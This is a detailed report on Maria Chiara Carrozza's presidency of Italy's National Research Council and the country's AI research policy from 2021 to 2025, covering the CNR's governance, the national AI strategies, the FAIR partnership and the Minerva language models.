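# Maria Chiara Carrozza and Italian AI research policy during her presidency of the CNR, 2021–2025

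## Carrozza, the CNR and who decides Italian research policy

Maria Chiara Carrozza (born in Pisa in 1965) is an Italian bioengineer and former politician. From April 2021 to May 2025 she was president of the National Research Council (Consiglio Nazionale delle Ricerche, CNR), Italy's main public research body. During her presidency, the Italian government adopted two national strategies on artificial intelligence, and the CNR proposed and coordinated FAIR, an AI research partnership that a ministry funded with European recovery money. Her office put her close to both, but a CNR president can decide few things alone, and how far Carrozza shaped Italian AI research policy depends on what those powers were.

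### Career and appointment

Carrozza took a degree in physics, then specialised in bioengineering and made her career in biorobotics at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a research university in Pisa. ANSA's *First woman head of research council tapped* (2021) lists her subjects as rehabilitation engineering, wearable robots, cybernetic hands, tactile sensors and devices that replace or strengthen arms and legs, and credits her with twelve patents. She also founded a wearable robotics start-up, according to the Italian Institute of Technology's *Interview with Professor Maria Chiara Carrozza, President of CNR* (2021).

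In 2007 she became rector of Sant'Anna, the youngest rector in Italian academic history at the time. According to Internet Festival's speaker biography, *Maria Chiara Carrozza*, she was rector until 2013, a member of parliament from 2013 to 2018, minister of education, university and research in 2013 and 2014, and scientific director of the Don Gnocchi foundation, a non-profit hospital and research organisation, from 2018 to 2021. The ministry she led for ten months supervised the CNR, so she knew that relationship from the ministry's side before she became the CNR's president.

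Carrozza was appointed president of the CNR on 12 April 2021 after a long delay, and was the first woman to hold the post. The term of her predecessor, the physicist Massimo Inguscio, was due to end in February 2020, but emergency pandemic legislation extended it to the end of that year. A government crisis then delayed the choice of a successor again. Research Professional News reported that Lucio d'Alessandro, a sociologist and university rector whom the board had elected vice president, stood in as president.

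The presidency was vacant while Italy was drafting its National Recovery and Resilience Plan (Piano Nazionale di Ripresa e Resilienza, PNRR), the time-limited programme of EU-financed spending that followed the pandemic. *Finally, a new president for the National Research Council* (Defez and Mocella, 2021) put the plan's research and development investments at about 14 billion euros and said that the vacancy had left the CNR without strong management during the negotiations. Many CNR staff disliked the draft and feared that it would diminish the council's role. Defez and Mocella were CNR researchers with a stake in the matter, but the timing supports their account. The government was to send the final plan to Brussels by the end of April, less than three weeks after Carrozza took office, which left her almost no time to influence it.

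### What the CNR is

The CNR dates from 1923 and works in every field of science and the humanities. It belongs to the state, has scientific and financial autonomy, and answers to the Ministry of University and Research (MUR). The Court of Auditors (Corte dei conti) reports to parliament on the CNR's finances every year. According to its *Determinazione e relazione sul risultato del controllo eseguito sulla gestione finanziaria* (2025), the CNR had 88 research institutes in seven departments and 8,538 permanent staff at the end of 2023. No department is devoted to AI, and information technology shares one with engineering, energy and transport.

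Salaries take up most of the CNR's regular funding. The Corte dei conti's *Determinazione e relazione sul risultato del controllo eseguito sulla gestione finanziaria* (2023) cited the CNR's own forecast that staff costs would reach 90.38 per cent of its ordinary state grant once it completed its planned hiring. The CNR's internal auditors had already warned that such costs were compromising its research programmes. A president who wanted to promote a particular field, such as AI, had little uncommitted money inside the organisation and had to look for outside grants.

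### What the president can decide

The statute in force under Carrozza dates from July 2018. The board adopted the revised text in December 2017 (*Approvazione Statuto del Consiglio Nazionale delle Ricerche*, 2017). On her own authority, the president legally represents the CNR, conducts its relations with other institutions and oversees its activities. She convenes the board and sets its agenda. She also appoints the scientific councils that advise the departments, and chairs the CNR's general scientific council but has no vote on it. The board chooses a director general, who is responsible for management.

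Nearly all other important decisions go to the board of directors, which has five members including the president. The university rectors' conference proposes three names for one seat, and the chambers of commerce and the employers' federation Confindustria propose three for another. The standing conference of the state and the regions designates a fourth member, and the CNR's researchers and technologists elect the fifth. The minister appoints all five by decree. Three members make a quorum, a majority of those present decides, and the president's vote breaks a tie.

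One vote in five is not much, but the statute has the board act on the president's proposal over a long list of matters, from the budget to the founding of institutes. Control of the agenda and of the proposals is where a president's influence mostly lies. The division of powers looks like this:

| Matter | President | Board | Ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal representation, institutional relations, board agenda | Decides | | |
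| Urgent measures that belong to the board | Adopts | Ratifies at its next meeting | |
| Three-year plan of activities | Proposes | Approves, by a majority of all members | Approves, if only by raising no objection |
| Foundations, companies and consortia that the CNR sets up or joins | Proposes | Decides | Approves |
| Creation or closure of departments | Proposes | Decides | Approves |
| Statute and internal regulations | Proposes | Adopts | Reviews |
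| Choice of president and board members | | Elects the vice president | Appoints |

Ministry review can delay CNR decisions for years. The board adopted new accounting rules in April 2019, and the ministry sent back comments that May. The CNR did not settle the matter until November 2024, after repeated complaints from the Court of Auditors. In that last round, the board accepted all the ministry's remarks within two weeks.

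The president has a limited power to act alone in an emergency. On 1 April 2025 Carrozza used it to name a CNR representative to the scientific and steering committee of Cyber 4.0, a technology competence centre in Rome. She probably had no other way to do it. According to a statement carried by Prima Pagina News (2025), the three board seats that the ministry had to fill had been empty since January, which left two members on a board that needs three to meet. A new board approved her choice on 11 July, in CNR's *Ratifica del decreto d'urgenza della Presidente* (2025), more than six weeks after she had left.

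Carrozza seems to have seen the office in much the same way. In an interview with Corriere della Sera two days after her appointment (Sideri, 2021, *Carrozza*), she said she wanted to be a president who listened and a first among equals. She had no ready-made solutions and meant to study the CNR's own position before proposing reforms. She was wary of importing a model from MIT or Germany's Fraunhofer institutes.

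### Her acts, the CNR's acts and the ministries' decisions

Because power is split in this way, Carrozza's own acts need to be distinguished from those of the CNR. Her own acts are her public statements and writing, the advisory posts she accepted in her own name, and the few measures she could take without the board. The CNR's acts are its board's resolutions and the work of its institutes and departments, such as applying for a grant or founding a research partnership. Carrozza chaired the board and normally put the proposals to it, so she shares the credit and the blame for its resolutions. Her signature on a CNR document does not by itself show that the idea was hers, because the president signs as legal representative regardless of who proposed it.

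Ministries decide who sits on the CNR's board, which calls for research proposals to open, how much money each call offers and what form applicants must take. The government also adopts national strategies. The CNR can influence these decisions only by giving advice. Its statute tasks it with supporting public administrations with scientific and technical expertise, and allows its board to propose research projects of high strategic value for the country to the government. If a minister follows such advice, the decision is still the minister's, and any claim that the CNR influenced it needs separate evidence.

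### The reorganisation plan of 2022

Parliament, the ministry and the CNR all took part in the largest internal reform of Carrozza's presidency. Parliament started it with the budget law for 2022, passed in December 2021, which required the CNR's board to adopt a "plan of reorganisation and relaunch" within six months. The law provided 20 million euros if the board met the deadline, 60 million from 2022 onward, and a further 20 million a year from 2023 if monitoring went well. Of the 60 million, 10 million was for giving permanent posts to temporary staff and the rest was for the reorganisation. The ministry appointed a committee of outside scientists, the Supervisory Board, to help draft the plan and then monitor it.

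The CNR's board approved the plan on 28 June 2022, just inside the limit. On 1 September the ministry asked for changes. The board made them on 13 September, and the ministry had approved the revised plan by the end of the month.

The main scientific change was that the CNR would classify its work by the fields the European Research Council uses to judge grant applications, rather than by the traditional Italian list of academic disciplines. Each researcher would choose one main field and several secondary ones, so that someone who writes software to read medical scans could belong to both computing and medicine. The other changes were largely administrative: a new recruitment system, central services for the institutes, safer buildings and lower energy use.

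The Corte dei conti's summary of the plan lists no measures on AI. Its digital items concern computer security and the software for accounts and personnel. The new classification might have helped AI research indirectly, because much of that research crosses disciplines, but the CNR was slow to introduce it. By May 2024 the CNR had finished everything due in 2022 but had not begun to choose leaders for the new fields, a step planned for 2023. The reorganisation is therefore poor evidence of any AI policy.

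### The recovery plan and its deadlines

The PNRR had a far greater effect on what Italian researchers did in these years, and the ministry (MUR) took the lead in it. Between December 2021 and June 2022 MUR opened four calls, covering national research centres, regional "innovation ecosystems", extended partnerships (programmes that join universities, research bodies and companies, FAIR among them) and health technology. It required every proposal to follow a "hub and spoke" design, in which a hub with its own permanent legal personality is responsible for carrying out the project and the spokes do the research.

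The call for extended partnerships came out on 15 March 2022, and the ten hubs that the CNR joined under it were all founded between 19 and 27 September. In six months, which is quick for public research, the partners had to agree on a programme, divide it up, win the competition and set up a new legal body. The timetable favoured groups that already knew each other and had research under way, and it left little time to debate which questions Italy ought to fund.

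By the court's count, the CNR joined 26 of these new bodies. It was the promoter of three: a national biodiversity centre, a medical robotics initiative called Fit4MedRob, and FAIR. Most of the 26 are foundations. In the Corriere interview, Sideri had asked Carrozza about Inguscio's idea of combining public funds with the greater freedom of private-law foundations, as at the Italian Institute of Technology. She answered that it was too early to discuss. A year and a half later the CNR was a member of more than a dozen foundations, because the ministry had required stable legal bodies and most lead applicants had chosen that form.

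The CNR also used temporary funding to hire people on fixed-term contracts. It had 78 such employees at the end of 2022 and 781 a year later, and outside funds paid for all but nine of the 781. The Corte dei conti's table does not separate PNRR contracts from other outside grants, but the increase came in the hubs' first full year. In 2021, Carrozza had told IIT that the recovery plan was a great opportunity but that Italy needed "structural and ongoing investments", above all in basic research. Her successor has since raised the same concern in a CNR press statement, in which he thanked the minister and said that the council was counting on certainty of investment and continuity of research.

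Spending under the plan ran late. By the end of September 2024, Italy had spent 57.7 billion euros, about 30 per cent of the plan's resources and two thirds of what it had planned to spend by the end of that year, according to the Corte dei conti's *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione del PNRR* (2024). These figures cover every sector, not just research.

### The end of her term

A CNR president serves four years and may serve a second term. To fill the post, the minister appoints a selection committee, which publishes a notice, examines the candidates and proposes up to five names. The minister then picks one. Anna Maria Bernini, the minister, named the committee to find Carrozza's successor in November 2024, but the notice did not appear until 12 June 2025, after Carrozza had left.

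Her four-year term ended in April 2025, and a 45-day extension kept her in office until 26 May, according to a statement carried by Prima Pagina News. Wikipedia's *Maria Chiara Carrozza* gives 25 May, but her term began on 12 April 2021, so 45 days after its last day is 26 May. For some weeks the CNR had neither a president nor a working board, and the same statement described its operations as seriously compromised. On 12 June the Ministero dell’Università e della Ricerca (2025) filled the three empty seats on the board. According to CNR's *Nomina Vice Presidente del Consiglio Nazionale delle Ricerche* (2025), the new board elected one of its members, Francesco Svelto, as vice president on 23 June, to stand in until the minister chose a president.

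Bernini appointed Andrea Lenzi president of the CNR on 25 July 2025. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andrea Lenzi is the new president of the CNR* describes him as an emeritus professor of endocrinology at Sapienza University in Rome, and quotes the minister's thanks to Carrozza for her work. The decree of the Ministero dell’Università e della Ricerca (2025) gives him a two-year term instead of the usual four. It cites a law under which retired people may hold such posts only without pay and for at most two years, which probably explains this.

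Carrozza returned to university work and is professor of biomedical engineering and biorobotics in the department of psychology at the University of Milano-Bicocca. She still held a chair there on 25 September 2026, when, according to Zazoom's *Dare forma all’intelligenza* (2026), she lectured at the University of Bergamo on how to give shape to artificial intelligence.

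## The CNR's part in Italy's two AI strategies

Italian governments adopted two national AI strategies while Carrozza was president, the first in November 2021 and the second in 2024. At least two CNR researchers advised the ministries on the first, but the document does not mention Carrozza. She sat on the committee that drafted the second.

### The Strategic Programme of 2021

MUR, the Ministry of Economic Development, and the ministry for technological innovation and the digital transition wrote the Italian Government's *Strategic Programme on Artificial Intelligence 2022-2024*, dated 24 November 2021. They set six objectives: to advance frontier research, make research less fragmented, develop trustworthy AI, help companies innovate, improve public services, and train and attract talent. They also chose eleven priority sectors, including manufacturing, agriculture and food, health, culture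 and tourism, and national security. The programme contains 24 policies: five on skills, eight on research, and eleven on the use of AI by companies and public offices.

The ministries thought that Italian AI researchers published good work but had too little money and worked in groups that were too small. Italy spent 1.45 per cent of GDP on research, against an EU average of 2.38 per cent. A doctoral researcher earned 15,343 euros a year, compared with 20,220 in France and 48,027 in Germany. Only 19.6 per cent of the AI researchers in a 2020 survey by a national university laboratory were women. Italy also produced far fewer patents per paper than comparable EU countries. Its private AI market was worth 300 million euros in 2020, about 3 per cent of the European market, while its economy was about 12 per cent of Europe's. The spending and pay figures cover all research, so they reflect poor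 research funding in general more than a problem particular to AI.

The Programme brought little new money for research. The ministries listed a "possible source of investment" for each research policy, usually a PNRR competition or a national science fund that was also open to other disciplines. Under the policy for attracting talent, for example, they listed 600 million euros for young researchers and noted that the fund did not specifically target AI.

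The ministries listed the CNR among the institutions doing AI research in Italy, along with the universities, the Italian Institute of Technology and the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research foundation. They included its High Performance Artificial Intelligence Center among the country's top computing facilities, and in a footnote they cited a CNR result on AI and quantum computing as evidence of the quality of Italian work. None of the 24 policies assigns the CNR a task by name.

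### The national doctorate

The CNR had a larger part in the national doctorate in AI, which the ministries presented as one of the strengths of Italian research. The programme's five federated courses share a common core, and each specialises in one area of application, such as health or industry. By November 2021 it had awarded 200 scholarships with a budget of 16 million euros. MUR paid about half, and the participating universities and research organisations paid the rest.

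The Programme's account of the doctorate mentions "three public research bodies" without naming them, but the *National Artificial Intelligence PhD Programme* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, lists the CNR as the responsible organisation. It says that a lead university runs each course with the CNR. The University of Pisa leads the course on AI and society. Marco Conti, who directed the CNR's Institute of Informatics and Telematics in Pisa from 2019 to 2024, coordinated the committee that developed the doctorate, according to his biography in the Government of Canada's *Canada-Italy Joint Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence*.

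Carrozza probably inherited this project. The *Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024-2026*, from the government's Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), dates the doctorate from the 2020–21 academic year. Even if the first students started later, the CNR and the universities must have done much of the planning before she took office in April 2021.

### Policy B.1 and the steering group

Policy B.1 mattered most for the CNR. It called for a hub-and-spoke network linking existing and new AI research centres, especially in fundamental research, so that scattered groups could take on larger problems together. For funding, the ministries pointed to the PNRR's 1.61 billion euros for extended partnerships, one of which they said would be for AI. They had therefore decided to fund a national AI partnership before the CNR applied to lead it and won with FAIR.

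The ministers also promised to create a permanent AI steering group inside the Interministerial Committee for the Digital Transition (CITD), which coordinates digital policy across the government. The group was to direct, monitor and evaluate the Programme and coordinate all later AI policy. It is unclear whether the group ever met. AgID's decision of November 2023 (*Determinazione direttoriale*) and a decree of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri (2026) both retrace how the government came to revise the Programme. Neither mentions the group, and according to both, the CITD itself decided on the revision on 6 July 2023. The CITD's (2025) summary of a later meeting, which had AI strategy on its agenda, does not mention the group either.

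### The experts of 2021

The ministries thanked nine experts for their help with the Programme: Marco Conti, Fosca Giannotti, Rita Cucchiara, Barbara Caputo, Michela Milano, Isabella Castiglioni, Giovanni Miragliotta, Juan Carlos de Martin and Giuseppe Magnifico. Prima Pagina News' *Intelligenza Artiticiale* (2021) reported their appointment in July 2021. Their task was to update the national strategy and make it consistent with the PNRR.

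Conti and Giannotti were both research directors at the CNR in Pisa. Giannotti had helped establish data mining as a field in Italy. She ran a data mining laboratory and coordinated SoBigData, a European network of 32 data science centres. Prima Pagina News described the other seven only as academics, so the CNR may have had other links to the group.

Two of the group's nine members came from the CNR, a large share for one institution, but the ministries appointed them as individual experts. The Programme thanks neither Carrozza nor the CNR as a body, and it does not show who wrote which policy. After advising on the Programme, Conti helped lead FAIR, the partnership that carried out B.1, as president of its technical-scientific committee. This is good evidence that CNR researchers were involved in the policy, but much weaker evidence of any influence by Carrozza, who had been president of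 the CNR for little more than three months when the group was formed.

### The committee of 2023

Carrozza's own documented involvement began under the next government. Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for technological innovation in the prime minister's office, set up a coordination committee by decree on 13 October 2023. Its thirteen members were to analyse the effects of AI and prepare a new national strategy.

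AgID's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023) lists Carrozza among them as president of the CNR. The coordinator was Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist at the University of Calabria and president of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence. The other members were:

- Viviana Acquaviva, an astrophysicist at the City University of New York
- Paolo Benanti, a professor at the Pontifical Gregorian University and adviser to Pope Francis on AI
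- Guido Boella, deputy rector of the University of Turin
- Marco Camisani Calzolari, a science communicator
- Virginio Cantoni, an emeritus professor at the University of Pavia
- Rita Cucchiara, an engineer at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia
- Agostino La Bella, a professor of engineering management at Rome Tor Vergata
- Silvestro Micera, of the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne
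- Giuliano Noci, a professor of strategy and marketing at the Politecnico di Milano
- Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta, a constitutional lawyer at Milano-Bicocca
- Ranieri Razzante, who taught courses on money laundering and cybersecurity

Only Cucchiara had also been one of the 2021 experts. By July 2024, when the government published the strategy, the committee had a fourteenth member, Antonio Teti, according to AgID (2024).

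It is hard to tell what Carrozza contributed. A technical secretariat of 19 people, who had to sign a confidentiality undertaking, took the minutes, prepared the committee's papers and drafted the final summary of its work, which was due by 31 January 2024. AgID credited the strategy to the committee as a whole. Istat's *Quindicesima Conferenza Nazionale di Statistica* (2024) does list Carrozza as a speaker at a public round table on the national AI strategy in Rome in July 2024.

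She may also have been given the seat because she was president of the CNR. In May 2026 Butti set up a new committee to prepare the strategy for 2026 to 2028. The decree of the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri lists Andrea Lenzi, with his title of CNR president, but not Carrozza. Five of the original thirteen members returned, including Greco. The decree describes the members as experts in AI, but Lenzi is an endocrinologist, which suggests that the government wanted the CNR's president on the committee regardless of field. Carrozza's work in robotics was much closer to AI, so her expertise may also have counted in 2023.

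### How the second strategy differed

The 2024–2026 Strategy contains 27 actions: six each for research and public administration, five for companies, seven for training, and three to support the rest. In the introduction, the committee attributed the need for a new plan to the arrival of generative AI and changes in regulation. It was more worried about dependence on foreign technology than the ministries had been in 2021. It warned that Italians who only used systems built elsewhere would import the values built into them, and it wanted Italy to develop some of its own technology.

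For research, the committee therefore proposed competitive funding for Italian and multilingual language models and for multimodal models, which also handle images or sound. (The English edition describes this as designing "Italian Large Molecule Manufacturers", evidently a translation error.) In this area, the 2021 Programme had proposed only a shared collection of Italian texts and recordings for others to train models on. The committee also wanted small interdisciplinary projects, a "grand challenge" programme for high-risk fundamental research, and two-year joint programmes with other countries.

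The committee's main concern about existing research was what would happen when the PNRR ended. Recovery money had paid for many young AI researchers on fixed-term contracts, and the committee expected that normal funding could not keep them. It called for an extraordinary hiring plan in universities, research bodies and companies, citing Germany's 500 million euros for 150 new AI professorships for comparison. It also recommended investing more in FAIR and left open the possibility of reorganising it.

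In 2021 Carrozza had made a similar point about lasting investment, and the CNR's fixed-term staff had grown tenfold during 2023. The hiring plan therefore suited her views and the CNR's interests. But every university in the PNRR partnerships had the same problem, and most of the committee were university professors, so the passage may not have come from her.

The doctorate faced a similar gap. It had enrolled about 150 students in each of its first three cycles. MUR grants had paid for the first two cycles, while the third was funded mainly by the PNRR. To keep the doctorate going, the committee asked for co-funding of at least 40 scholarships a year for each of the five courses, or at least 200 a year.

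The committee dropped the idea of a steering group for coordination and instead proposed a Foundation for Artificial Intelligence directly controlled by the prime minister's office. The foundation would manage a fund, keep a registry of datasets and models, check progress against targets and publish an annual report. This continued a shift of responsibility away from the research ministry (MUR), which had been a joint author of the 2021 Programme, whereas the 2023 committee worked directly for Butti. An AI law of September 2025 made the prime minister's office responsible for preparing the strategy and requires it only to consult MUR on research and higher education. The CNR answers to MUR, so a seat on Butti's committee allowed its president to take part in the process without going through the ministry.

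Carrozza's seat on the committee did not bring the CNR a larger role in the research plans. None of the six research actions gives it a task of its own. The committee named it as one of several research bodies in FAIR and as an early funder of the doctorate.

### The OECD's review

In 2024 the OECD surveyed and interviewed EU governments about their progress on the European Commission's coordinated plan for AI. According to the note on Italy in its report, *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, the Department for Digital Transformation in the prime minister's office is responsible for carrying out the new strategy, acting through AgID. The OECD found no central budget for the strategy, which was funded through separate initiatives, many financed by the EU recovery fund.

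The note is mostly an inventory. It shows that some things the 2021 Programme called for or built on existed by 2024, such as FAIR and a doctorate with 61 participating institutions, but the OECD did not check which of the 24 policies the government had carried out. For many initiatives, including the doctorate, the note lists funding as "not reported". The CNR appears only as a partner in FAIR.

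Other figures are of little use for measuring progress. The ministries counted more than 200 university AI curricula in 2021, and the 2023 committee counted just over 160, but the difference more likely reflects different definitions than a real fall. The committee did find that Italy was still near the bottom in Europe for AI patents and start-ups, a weakness already identified in 2021.

### The Canada–Italy group

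Carrozza's other official post in AI policy was co-chair of the Canada–Italy Joint Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence. The group came out of a cooperation plan that prime ministers Giorgia Meloni and Justin Trudeau announced at the 2024 G7 summit in Puglia. It first met on 24 October 2024, online, and the CNR announced it the next day in *Canada-Italy Consultative Group to Address Global Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Established* (2024). The Canadian co-chair was Mona Nemer, the government's chief science adviser.

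Under the Government of Canada's *Canada-Italy Joint Advisory Group (JAG) on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Terms of Reference*, the group was to choose priorities for joint work on AI, plan calls for proposals, encourage agreements between research institutions and draw up work plans. The suggested fields were health sciences, transport and cybersecurity. Each country had a co-chair and six other members, and Conti, Cucchiara and Greco were on the Italian side. The co-chairs planned and led the meetings, which gave Carrozza more influence than she had as one of thirteen members of Butti's committee. But the group had no shared budget and could not fund research itself.

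She held the post for about seven months before leaving the CNR, and the group's concrete results came later. In December 2025 the two countries were still preparing a first project, which would connect researchers with small and medium-sized companies, and discussing how to fund joint calls, according to the Embassy of Italy in Ottawa's *Statement on Canada-Italy Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In September 2026 the CNR opened a call under the group's programme for nine to thirteen research stays in Canada of two to three weeks each, as Italian Network's *Ricerca scientifica italiana nel mondo* (2026) reported. The CNR still leads the Italian side of the group, which also planned a forum there for 3 and 4 December 2026.

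## FAIR, the AI research partnership coordinated by the CNR

Future Artificial Intelligence Research (FAIR) is the partnership that carried out policy B.1 of the 2021 Programme. Universities, research bodies and companies did the research, mainly between 2023 and 2025. The partnership is unrelated to the FAIR principles for research data.

### From the call to the launch

In its call of 15 March 2022, MUR offered money for ten to fourteen extended partnerships on themes it had already chosen. The first theme was the foundations of AI. The CNR submitted a proposal for it together with the AI laboratory of CINI, an inter-university computing consortium, according to Politecnico di Milano's *FAIR* (2023).

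MUR's *Decreto Direttoriale n. 1243* (2022), dated 2 August, moved one proposal for each of the fourteen themes to a second phase. FAIR had scored 118 points out of 140, the second-lowest total in MUR's *Proposte progettuali ammesse alla fase 2* (2022). The quantum technology partnership scored 138 and the infectious diseases partnership 106. The AI proposal clearly did not stand out, though small gaps mean little because different reviewers may have marked different themes.

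In *Future Artificial Intelligence Research (hereafter FAIR)*, the project record held by the ministry, MUR, the partners presented FAIR as the Italian AI community's answer to the 2021 Programme. AI had advanced quickly, they wrote, but organisations mostly used it where mistakes did little harm. Hospitals, public offices and safety-critical industries held back, above all because users did not understand the systems' assumptions and limits and so did not trust them. The partners wrote that "we need an AI that does not yet exist", and wanted it to work with people, recognise its own limitations and adapt to new situations. They thought this required basic research across several disciplines.

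FAIR's plan predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It had no separate research theme for language models, although a language model later became FAIR's best-known result.

The launch took place on 9 and 10 March 2023 at the CNR's research area in Pisa. Researchers and company representatives introduced the project on the first day, and the partners presented its scientific road map on the second.

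### The hub and the spokes

FAIR's hub is a non-profit foundation with its seat at the same CNR site in Pisa. The partners had originally planned a consortium company (*società consortile*) instead. Each of the ten spokes has its own theme, and the ministry's record lists them as follows:

| Spoke | Theme | Leader | Other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-centred AI | University of Pisa | Scuola Normale Superiore, CNR |
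| 2 | Integrative AI | Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK) | University of Trento |
| 3 | Resilient AI | Campus Bio-Medico University of Rome | University of Naples Federico II, CNR |
| 4 | Adaptive AI | Politecnico di Milano | Bocconi University |
| 5 | High-quality AI | Sapienza University of Rome | CNR |
| 6 | Symbiotic AI | University of Bari | National Institute for Nuclear Physics (INFN) |
| 7 | Edge and exascale AI | Politecnico di Torino | SISSA, a graduate school in Trieste |
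| 8 | Pervasive AI | University of Bologna | CNR, INFN |
| 9 | Green-aware AI | University of Calabria | CNR |
| 10 | Sustainable bio-socio-cognitive AI | Italian Institute of Technology (IIT), with the University of Catania as co-leader | CNR, INFN |

The CNR belongs to six spokes, more than any other partner, but leads none. *The future of Artificial Intelligence passes through the FAIR partnership*, published on the ministry's research portal, ResearchItaly, places three spokes in the south, at Bari, Cosenza and Naples, so Federico II probably took over the third spoke from Campus Bio-Medico before work began.

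Researchers in Spoke 2, for example, observe that current AI does well on narrow tasks, or on problems that divide into independent parts, but not on problems whose parts are all connected. They therefore combine systems that learn from data with systems that reason from an explicit model of the world. In one project, the Province of Trento asked whether AI could improve its services, and the researchers chose to work on tourism. A learning system predicts how many visitors will come, and a "what-if" tool compares possible responses and recommends one, such as adding parking. According to FBK's *AI for the future of Italy* (2025), the results of the trial are now available to public administrations throughout Italy.

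Spoke 4 is much more theoretical and studies how a system can keep learning when its surroundings change. Politecnico di Milano lists three problems: the learning theory behind adaptation, the mathematics of training deep neural networks (where a method can settle on a solution that is not the best), and the kinds of environment whose structure allows firmer guarantees that a system will adapt.

Seven "transversal projects" connect the spokes on problems that several of them share:

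- legal and ethical design of trustworthy AI
- vision, language and systems that combine them
- learning and reasoning, from individuals to whole societies
- robots and other autonomous systems that know when to ask for human supervision
- the mathematics and physics of why machine learning works
- new forms of machine learning, such as continual learning (the record groups this with the previous project as "frontiers of machine learning")
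- data and infrastructure

Specialists in law, ethics and philosophy lead the first of these, and six spokes contribute to it. Their plans included ways to measure whether a system complies with the AI Act, then still a proposal.

### Twenty-seven participants or twenty-five partners

The ministry's record lists 27 participants, but the organisers of the launch named 25 partners: fourteen universities, four research bodies and seven companies. The launch lists leave out CINI and the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, probably because the ministry assigns neither to a spoke. The higher number still appeared in later publicity, such as Fondazione Sistema Toscana's *AI*, which mentions 27 members but lists the same 25.

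The companies are Bracco Imaging, Deloitte, Expert.ai, Intesa Sanpaolo, Leonardo, Lutech and STMicroelectronics. The partners expected them to supply difficult practical problems and to host some of the new postdoctoral researchers for part of their time.

### Who ran FAIR, and what Carrozza did

Giuseppe De Pietro, director of the CNR's Institute for High Performance Computing and Networks, became president of the foundation. Marco Conti, also from the CNR, became president of the scientific and technical committee. The CNR led no spoke, but it supplied the partnership's two most senior people and its headquarters.

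Carrozza's role is less clear. As president, she would normally have proposed FAIR's foundation to the board in 2022, but that is not evidence that she chose the research themes or the people. AI specialists appear to have written the plan, and the CNR already had several, including Conti.

Carrozza supported FAIR in public. On 4 March, probably in 2024, she spoke in Florence when the foundation launched its funding calls for companies. De Pietro also spoke, as did a MUR official, a Tuscan regional minister and representatives of two business associations.

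### The budget

FAIR's approved cost was 122.04 million euros. MUR granted 114.49 million, or 94 per cent, and the partners had to find the other 7.55 million. They had to pass on 45.4 million, 40 per cent of the grant, to outside organisations through cascade calls. That left about 69 million of the grant for the partners' own work, or 23 million a year for three years.

The ministry awarded all fourteen grants on 11 October 2022, in nearly equal amounts. According to MUR's *Decreti di ammissione al finanziamento Avviso D.D. 341 del 15.03.2022*, FAIR's was the smallest, by about 6,000 euros, and the largest exceeded it by only 1.4 million euros. The four proposals with the highest scores each received about 115.9 million euros, so a much better evaluation raised a grant by little more than one per cent.

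The grants total almost exactly the 1,610 million euros that the government had set aside for extended partnerships. FAIR received 7.1 per cent, or one fourteenth. MUR gave about as much to the foundations of AI as to sustainable food or ageing, and these figures show no sign that the CNR or Carrozza negotiated a larger grant for FAIR.

The money was then divided into small shares. FBK's *The newly established “Fair” foundation will manage 114 million from the PNRR* (2023) puts Spoke 2's budget at 10 million euros over three years, for two institutions. Politecnico di Torino reports 5.43 million euros for its part in FAIR as leader of Spoke 7.

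The spokes, rather than the hub, ran the cascade calls. They published the calls, took applications from outside organisations and paid the winners, according to the definitions in FBK's *Bando a Cascata Imprese*. The calls the foundation presented in Florence offered up to 11.9 million euros to large companies, smaller firms and start-ups. That is about a quarter of the cascade budget, and most of the rest presumably went to universities and research bodies. De Pietro described the calls as a first step in opening the partnership to others.

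### Targets and results

At the launch, the partners had 350 researchers. They planned to recruit another 150 on fixed-term contracts and 100 doctoral students, partly by expanding the national doctorate in AI. CNR gave the same figures. The partners also wanted women to make up 33 per cent of those involved by the end, a high target given that women were about 20 per cent of Italian researchers in the field. More than 100 companies had expressed interest, and the partners expected to involve 300 after eighteen months and over 600 after three years.

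It is not clear whether FAIR met any of these targets. In December 2025 FBK repeated the launch figures of 350 researchers and 25 partners. UniBo NLP's *FAIR*, from a language technology group at the University of Bologna, puts the number of researchers at over 1,000, which may include new recruits and people paid through cascade calls. Neither source gives figures for total hires, women hired or participating companies.

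The partners presented their results at a conference in Rome from 10 to 12 December 2025, which I3P's *General Conference FAIR 2025* (2025) called the project's final conference. I3P, a start-up incubator in Turin, had run an acceleration programme for FAIR that year, and start-ups from the programme pitched to investors on the second day. The scientific sessions covered energy-efficient AI, explainable AI, health, language models and systems that combine text, images and sound. Bruno Lepri of FBK presented work with Andrea Passerini of the University of Trento on "algorithmic recourse": when an automated system refuses someone a loan or a job, a second system suggests what that person could realistically change to get a different answer.

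### Minerva

FAIR's most visible product is Minerva, a family of large language models that Roberto Navigli's group at Sapienza trained from scratch on Italian and English. The group controlled the training data from the start, whereas most Italian-language models at the time were adaptations of foreign ones. Cineca, the universities' computing consortium, provided its Leonardo supercomputer.

The first Minerva models came out in April 2024, and the largest had 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). According to Sapienza University of Rome, the team trained them on more than 500 billion words. Minerva 7B followed on 26 November 2024, with 7 billion parameters and about 1.5 trillion words of training text, according to the university's *The Italian way to future chatbots*. The researchers then trained it on instructions written in Italian so that it could hold a conversation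 and avoid offensive answers. Fifteen people worked on it, for more than five months according to the university.

Sapienza NLP's *Model Card for Minerva-7B-base-v1.0* gives the training data as 1.14 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in Italian, the same amount in English and 200 billion of computer code. The group calls Minerva "truly open" in both data and model, which slightly overstates its openness. Anyone can use the model under a free licence and see which text collections the group drew on, but the European Open Source AI Index's *Minerva* notes that the group used only part of those collections and did not release the selection. An outside team therefore could not repeat the training exactly.

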